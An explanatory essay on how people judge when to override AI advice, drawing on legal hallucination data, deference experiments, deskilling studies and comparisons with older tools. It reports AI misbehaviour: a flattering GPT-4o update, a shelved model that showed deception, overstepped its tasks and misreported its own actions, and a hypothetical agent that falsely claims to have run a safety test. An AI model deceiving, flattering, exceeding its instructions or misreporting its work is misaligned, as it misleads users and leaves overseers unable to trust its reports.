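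Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 23 November 2026 the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But new cases have become less frequent, falling from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models.

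The latest figures will probably rise, because some decisions reach the database late. Its present total implies about 940 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it held in December 2025. Still, AI use was growing while the count fell, so the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented material has probably fallen faster than the count.

Charlotin doesn't think the problem is very large, and 2,334 is a small number compared with the millions of cases that courts handle each year. But the database can't provide an error rate, because it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing.

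Most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, who often cannot afford a lawyer and may not know how to look up a case. Lawyers have less excuse for not checking citations. If one AI-supplied citation in 100 is invented, and filing it leads to a $2,500 penalty, as American courts imposed in two of the April 2026 cases, then looking up each citation takes a minute or two and saves $25 on average.

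Judges have made the same mistake. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia set aside a trial court's order in a case where, according to the database, both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on invented or misrepresented cases. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award cited authorities that did not exist.

As models invent fewer court cases, more of the remaining errors may involve real cases that do not support the argument. These resemble the real-word errors that spell-checkers missed. Looking up the name confirms only that the case exists, so someone has to read the case to find the mistake.

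### When the chatbot is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania tested what people do with wrong answers to questions they could work out themselves. They used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

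In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had got it right. The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly, including those on which they chose not to consult the AI.

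| | No AI available | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their first study, people with access to an AI consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without AI, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

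The 80% overstates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only cases in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. Where first answers were not recorded, it compares people who had advice with people who did not. In Shaw and Nave's first study, this comparison shows that wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

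Right advice raised it by about 25 points, so people did better overall with the AI, even though it was wrong half the time. At these rates, people who relied on an assistant to the same extent would break even if it were right only about 36% of the time. Real assistants are right far more often than that on such questions.

Rewards and feedback made people reject wrong answers about twice as often (42% versus 20%). They also made people follow right answers slightly more often, so people were not simply becoming more suspicious. But most of those who earned rewards did well without AI too, and wrong advice still left them about 19 points below their unaided accuracy. Without rewards, the gap was about 12 points. These gaps are approximate because the unaided figures come from one question per person. Everyone who received rewards also received feedback, so the study cannot show which mattered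 more.

Time pressure did not make people noticeably worse at telling right advice from wrong. In the second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Among frequent AI users, those with a time limit answered 71% of questions correctly when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for those without a limit. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, which suggests that stated trust has some connection with behaviour.

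People may also stop admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI was usually wrong. Access to it nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without rewards for accuracy, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own. Here too, rewarding accuracy led people to override the AI more often.

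### Doctors who received faulty advice

Wrong advice from AI affects even doctors, who know far more about their subject than most chatbot users do about theirs. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, as about 70% of them did. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the errors affected three of the six cases, and that doctors in that group averaged about 73%, compared with 85% in the group that received no errors.

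Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the 12-point gap may come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that compared AI advice with no advice. Right suggestions greatly improved their diagnoses, while wrong ones made them less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that junior staff and non-specialists agreed with wrong suggestions more often. Showing the AI's reasons did not reliably help, and sometimes increased trust in wrong advice.

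Wrong AI suggestions misled experienced radiologists less than inexperienced ones in a study of mammograms (breast X-rays) by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how 27 radiologists rated 50 images on a standard scale while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions had given the radiologists some reason to trust the system, and nobody had told them how often it would then be wrong.

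Doctors in ordinary practice may be more independent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients, in which researchers tested whether specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments. They compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and could hardly tell them apart. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a few doctors who wrongly followed the chatbot would be hard to detect this way. The doctors may also have agreed with the chatbot because it was right.

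### When people should have followed the AI

Researchers plant errors in an AI's advice to test whether people defer to it too much. But when an AI is more accurate than its users, they often make more mistakes by overriding it than they would by following it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and people overrode it in 30.5% of cases. They rejected right advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. They were therefore right about 64% of the time (75 − 20.8 + 9.7), 11 points less often than if they had always followed the AI.

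People rejected 39% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice, which is better than random. But right advice was three times as common, so they made about two bad overrides for each good one. The researchers also varied how they presented the advice. Between two of these versions, people went from following 68% of right advice to following 77%, but from rejecting 44% of wrong advice to rejecting 35%. Overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67% because people deferred more, although they had become no better at spotting errors.

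Doctors have missed out on good advice too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024. In that trial, access to GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. A later trial of patient care found that GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions.

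Such results may arise partly because people treat the AI's opinion as just another piece of evidence and give it too little weight. In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' average accuracy, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

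In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better. This makes sense if being able to do a task also helps people judge when the AI is wrong. It also fits the case of the Chinese loan officers who improved on an AI's recommendations, since they could ask applicants for information the AI did not have. Doctors in the GPT-4 trial had only the same written cases as the model.

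### Learning where a system fails

People can learn when to override an AI if they find out whether it was right, as they did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But learning that an assistant is always wrong is easier than learning which of its answers are wrong.

In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran a study using a game in which people repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI's recommendation. The AI's errors followed a pattern, and players did better when the pattern was simple and consistent. Someone can learn that a chatbot is bad at counting letters in a word, but it is much harder to learn that it is unreliable on a certain kind of tax question only when two exceptions apply, because few users will ask such a question often enough to notice the pattern.

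Programmers are well placed to learn how reliable an AI agent is, since they can run its code and see whether it works. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, its staff went from stepping in 5.4 times to 3.3 times per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They were apparently overriding it less because it needed less correction. Anthropic measured the success rate itself. Its staff also know the product unusually well, so other users may judge the agent's abilities less accurately.

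### Advice from a banker and an AI

Companies and regulators often want a person to review an AI's advice before customers receive it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects customers, in a study with one of Germany's largest savings banks. The researchers built a model that advised on investing in personal loans, then let bankers change its advice as they saw fit. The bankers changed the kind of advice considerably, but its average quality stayed about the same.

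The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first decision and then received, at random, advice from the AI, joint advice from the bankers and the AI, or the same joint advice described as coming from a banker alone. Customers' final decisions were closer to the advice when they knew a banker had been involved than when it came only from the AI. The difference was larger for riskier loans. Customers who received the joint advice also ended up better off financially.

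Customers followed the joint advice about equally closely whether or not they knew AI had contributed, so they don't seem to have reasoned that a banker and an AI would catch each other's mistakes. A further online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement mainly made people feel more comfortable with the advice.

A human reviewer can make people defer more to advice without improving it. This helped the bank's customers, who would otherwise have made too little use of good advice. If the advice had been bad, a banker's name on it could have cost them money, because they might have assumed that somebody had caught the errors.

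### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Reviewers can catch an AI's errors only if they keep the ability to do the work themselves. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

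Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

The centres did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a specialist in medical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas even if they have lost no skill. The patients may have differed too.

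The results with AI also raise doubts. Doctors who had the software switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier unaided rate. Yet AI usually improves detection. In 2024 Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined 44 randomized trials and found that doctors using AI detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. If AI was helping the Polish doctors too, something had reduced detection in both groups. Lost skill could explain the drop, but so could a heavier workload or a different mix of patients.

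Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have searched the screen less actively because they were used to the software marking growths for them. If so, they might recover quickly after a spell without it. Even if they did lose skill, patients benefit overall as long as the software is available and finds more adenomas than doctors did before they had it. The harm would fall on patients whose doctor depends on the software when it is switched off or misses a growth.

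Students may be harmed more, because they can come to rely on AI before they have learned the skill themselves. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without chatbots. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers instead of complete answers scored 127% higher in practice, and did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without one.

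## How AI systems differ from the older tools

The Turkish students did worse in an exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot, but most studies of calculators found no such harm. Since 2023, people have argued about whether the history of calculators is a good guide to AI, often by disputing the claim that a chatbot is a "calculator for words".

An early comparison of chatbots to calculators was partly a warning. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, Willison (2023) advised people to use chatbots to summarise or reword text they supplied, and not to rely on them for facts. That June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the phrase more reassuringly, telling students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words" and would change education without replacing learning (The Japan Times, 2023). Cluely, a start-up whose founder built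 a tool for cheating in job interviews, has used the comparison to defend cheating, arguing in its manifesto that the calculator and spellcheck were cheating too (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Critics quickly objected to comparing AI to a calculator. According to Willison's post, Andy Baio said that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, and Anthony Bucci said that it has a well-defined set of uses. Lodge, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *It's not like a calculator*, argued that no single comparison was adequate. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Lodge et al. (2023)*, explains that they sorted students' uses of AI by whether the student works alone or together with the machine, and by whether the machine takes over mental work or extends what the student can do. A calculator takes over work for a student working alone, while a chatbot can fit any of the four combinations.

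These critics are right that chatbots differ from calculators, but calculators are the simplest and most reliable of the five older tools. Forecasts, credit scores and satnavs already have some of the supposedly new features of AI.

### The same question, different answers

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If one token has a probability of 70% and another has 30%, about three answers in ten will continue with the second. Engineers can lower a setting called the temperature to favour the most likely token, and at zero the software always picks that token.

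Answers at temperature zero should therefore be identical, but they often aren't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives the same result. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

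A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the rounded result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. The answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

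Some of the variation in AI answers results from a choice to put speed first. Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which it added numbers, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, their best version of the changed software took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another system that builds on this work.

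The first difference between the answers was harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but other differences may not be. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when a model writes out its reasoning, small rounding differences near the start can lead to different reasoning and affect the model's accuracy.

A chatbot's answer to the same question can vary even when nothing relevant has changed. Forecasts, credit scores and satnav routes also change, but usually because of new observations, debts or traffic. This difference matters less than it seems, because a repeatable answer can still be wrong. A credit score calculated twice from a file that contains a stranger's debt will be wrong both times, and one calculator may always give 14 for 2 + 3 × 4 while another always gives 20.

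Variation can even help people catch mistakes. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues had language models answer the same question several times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Wide differences were a useful sign that a model was making something up. Weather forecasters use ensembles for a similar purpose. The method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time, and someone who asks only once sees no variation.

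### How much of the task the tool takes over

*The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, divides work with a tool into three stages: setting up the problem, turning the inputs into a result, and interpreting the result. A calculator does only the second, so friends using one to split a restaurant bill still have to decide which amounts to add and what to divide by. A chatbot can read a photo of the bill, decide who owes what and write the message asking for the money, so nobody needs to think about the sum.

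In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) argues that calculators did little harm because they were limited. A calculator could not set up a problem or construct a proof, so students still had to learn how. They had also usually learned some arithmetic first. AI can offer plausible work at every level, so its limits don't force students to learn any part of the subject themselves.

This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the results from Turkey. A chatbot there that gave hints instead of answers did no clear harm, so designers can apparently put the limits back. Voinea and colleagues recommend similar "study modes" that withhold full answers.

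A tool with a narrow task usually has a clear standard of success. A satnav either gets the driver to the right address or doesn't, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job will never find out how the other choice would have turned out. Lenders also never find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, yet they came to rely on credit scores.

Many other uses of AI are easy to check. A programmer can run the code, and anyone can compare a summary with the original text, which is one advantage of using a chatbot as Willison recommended. The comparison is still necessary, because Willison caught two AI search tools inventing details in text that should have come only from their search results.

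Osano points out that some checks are quick and limited, while others take almost as much ability as doing the work. Checking the solution to an equation means putting the number back in and seeing whether both sides match. Checking whether an epidemic forecast rests on sensible assumptions may take someone who could have made it. AI handles both kinds of task, so its users cannot rely on one way of checking as calculator users can.

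### Errors that read well

A calculator displays a wrong answer as a bare number, while a chatbot can give reasons for its wrong answer. Voinea and colleagues argue that such polished answers encourage people to treat them as finished. Osano adds that although a correct step-by-step explanation helps a student, an incorrect one makes a mistake more convincing.

Experiments support at least part of this. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to quiz questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer, people judged more accurately whether the answers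 were right.

Expressions of doubt can also change what people do. In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Such phrases help only if they appear mostly where the answer is wrong, because people couldn't use them to tell which answers to doubt if a chatbot hedged every one.

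Older tools make plausible mistakes too. A page with no red lines from the spellchecker looks correct even if it says "rolls" for "roles", and a satnav draws the same neat line along a highway and a dirt track. But people have never had much reason to treat a red line as a sign of intelligence, whereas they have long judged one another by how well they explain things. A clear, detailed explanation from a person is some evidence of knowledge. It is much weaker evidence from a language model, which can write clearly about things it gets wrong.

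### An update that flattered its users

Users can learn a tool's weaknesses only if those weaknesses stay the same for long enough, and an update can change an AI system's weaknesses. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning inclined to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

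OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding them for answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the new measure, along with other changes, weakened the measure that had been limiting flattery. Weather forecasters get their feedback from the weather, which their predictions don't affect. Thumbs-up ratings measure whether people liked an answer, which is a poor substitute for checking whether it was right.

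OpenAI itself deferred to measurements when it released the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the figures it had. The testers had evidence that the scores left out, as a loan officer does after meeting an applicant. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release based on such judgments even when the figures look good.

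OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The company expected the update that made the model sycophantic to have subtle effects, so it did not announce it in advance. Someone who had learned to trust ChatGPT's frank criticism of their writing could have spent the weekend of the update receiving praise from what looked like the same tool.

Other tools change too. The US National Weather Service keeps revising its blend of forecast models, and map companies constantly edit their maps. But the Weather Service published notices explaining its changes, and a new map does not alter how a satnav responds to a driver's worries. Most updates to AI systems improve them, so a user who remembers last year's mistakes may override a new model too often.

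### Systems that argue and systems that agree

When a driver ignores a satnav, it repeats the instruction or calculates a new route. A chatbot can respond to the driver's reasons for ignoring advice, and recent experiments show that AI systems can be very persuasive.

In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as people.

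Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing how an AI might talk someone out of an override. They had people answer quiz questions while a persuader, either a person or a model from Anthropic, argued for a right or wrong answer. More people went along with the AI, even though the human persuaders could earn money by succeeding. The AI raised people's scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones. A persuasive AI that is nearly always right would therefore prevent many mistaken overrides, but it would also prevent some correct ones when it is wrong.

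In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking with an AI about a political issue changed people's views more than reading an AI-written message. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

In all three experiments, the researchers had told the AI to persuade people. A chatbot without such an instruction may give in too easily when challenged. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. They argued for a wrong answer when the model had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. The models changed from wrong to right in about 44% of cases and from right to wrong in about 15%.

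When a chatbot changes its answer after a user objects, that doesn't prove the objection was sound. If it changes its answer for 60% of good objections and 60% of bad ones, the change is no evidence that the objection was good. A road sign is a better check on a satnav because the driver's opinion doesn't affect the sign.

Sometimes a chatbot agrees with its user from the start, so the user has no contrary advice to override. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Although the flattery made the advice worse, it led them to rate the answers as better and trust the AI more.

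### Whose interests the tool serves

In *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*, Rodriguez Louro (2025) objects that the calculator comparison suits AI companies, because "A neutral tool needs no accountability". But only some of the older tools are neutral. Fair Isaac built credit scores for lenders, who wanted to make money from borrowers. Free map apps carry advertising, and broadcasters have overstated the chance of rain to avoid complaints. Users can allow for such a bias if it is steady and they know about it. Viewers, for example, could assume that rain was less likely than forecast.

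An AI agent can also do things that neither its user nor its maker wants. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and how it reported its own actions.

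Such tests do not show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary work. OpenAI also caught the problem before release, which is what the tests are for. But a newer model did worse than an older one on the kind of behaviour users most need to rely on.

False reports are a new difficulty because they interfere with checking. If a satnav with a bad map directs a driver into a river, the driver can still see the river. If an AI agent skips a safety test and then reports that it ran the test, a person who reads only the report cannot catch the mistake. The person has to look at something the agent did not write, such as the testing software's record.

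### One system for many tasks

A fault in a satnav does not affect the same person's calculator. But if someone uses one AI system to plan a journey, check a contract and interpret a blood test, a single fault can affect all three. The GPT-4o update, for example, could have made every kind of advice more flattering at once. Users also cannot safely assume that a system good at one of these tasks is good at the others.

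The same breadth lets AI check its own work, or another system's, with very little effort. A second model can read every citation in a brief, while a tired lawyer checks only a few. But different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A second model is therefore a useful check, but less independent than it looks, much like the second position estimate on the *Royal Majesty*.

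### When the AI is better than the expert

An expert's disagreement with a tool becomes weaker evidence that the tool is wrong as the tool improves. If an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the expert's errors are independent of the AI's, the expert is right in half of their disagreements when the AI is also 90% accurate, but in less than 1% of them when the AI is 99.9% accurate.

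Calculators and next-day temperature forecasts have long outperformed nearly all their users. People can still override such a tool when they have evidence that the tool doesn't have, and the same is true of AI. A doctor who sees that an AI's diagnosis is based on another patient's notes should ignore it, however good the AI's diagnoses usually are.

People can check some answers that they could never have found. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. Software can verify a proof written in a formal language, although a person still has to confirm that the proof is of the right statement. Judgments that can't be checked this way are harder, such as the choice of a business strategy that may take ten years to fail. A person who disagrees with a much better adviser about such a judgment will usually be wrong and will have no quick way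 to find out.

### The tools side by side

The table compares typical versions of each tool.

| | Weather forecast | Credit score | Calculator | Spell-checker | Satnav | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Why the output changes** | New observations | New entries in the file | It rarely does | Software updates | Traffic and map edits | Chance, wording and updates |
| **Task** | Predict weather | Predict repayment | Do arithmetic | Find misspellings | Choose a route | Almost anything in words, and many actions |
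| **When users can find an error** | Within days | Months later, or never | At once, with an estimate | On rereading | On the road | At once, much later or never |
| **How an error looks** | Like any other forecast | Like any other score | A bare number | An unmarked word | A normal route | Fluent, often with reasons |
| **Response to an objection** | None | None | None | None | A new route | Argues or gives in |
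| **Other interests served** | Broadcasters' | Lenders' | Few | Few | Map companies' | Developers', and it may exceed its instructions |
| **Ability compared with people** | Better than the public, close to experts | Usually better than loan officers | Far better | Better on non-words, worse on wrong words | Better on unfamiliar roads | From worse than a novice to better than experts |

At least some of the older tools also give answers that change, receive software updates and reflect their makers' interests, so AI differs from them in these respects only in degree. AI's wider range of uses is a larger difference, but its effect depends on the task, because some of what people ask of AI is easier to check than a credit score.

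Fluent mistakes, persuasive arguments and false reports all make it harder to know when to override an AI. The same is true when the AI is more capable than the user, although most of the overrides that people then give up would have been mistakes.

Being able to question an AI system also makes it easier to judge when to override it. A chatbot's user can ask for its sources, its assumptions and the best case against its answer, then check them elsewhere. A borrower could not ask a 1970s scorecard why it had refused a loan, and a driver cannot ask most satnavs whether anyone has used a track this year. The loan experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that people make better decisions about when to override an algorithm if they can see its reasons.
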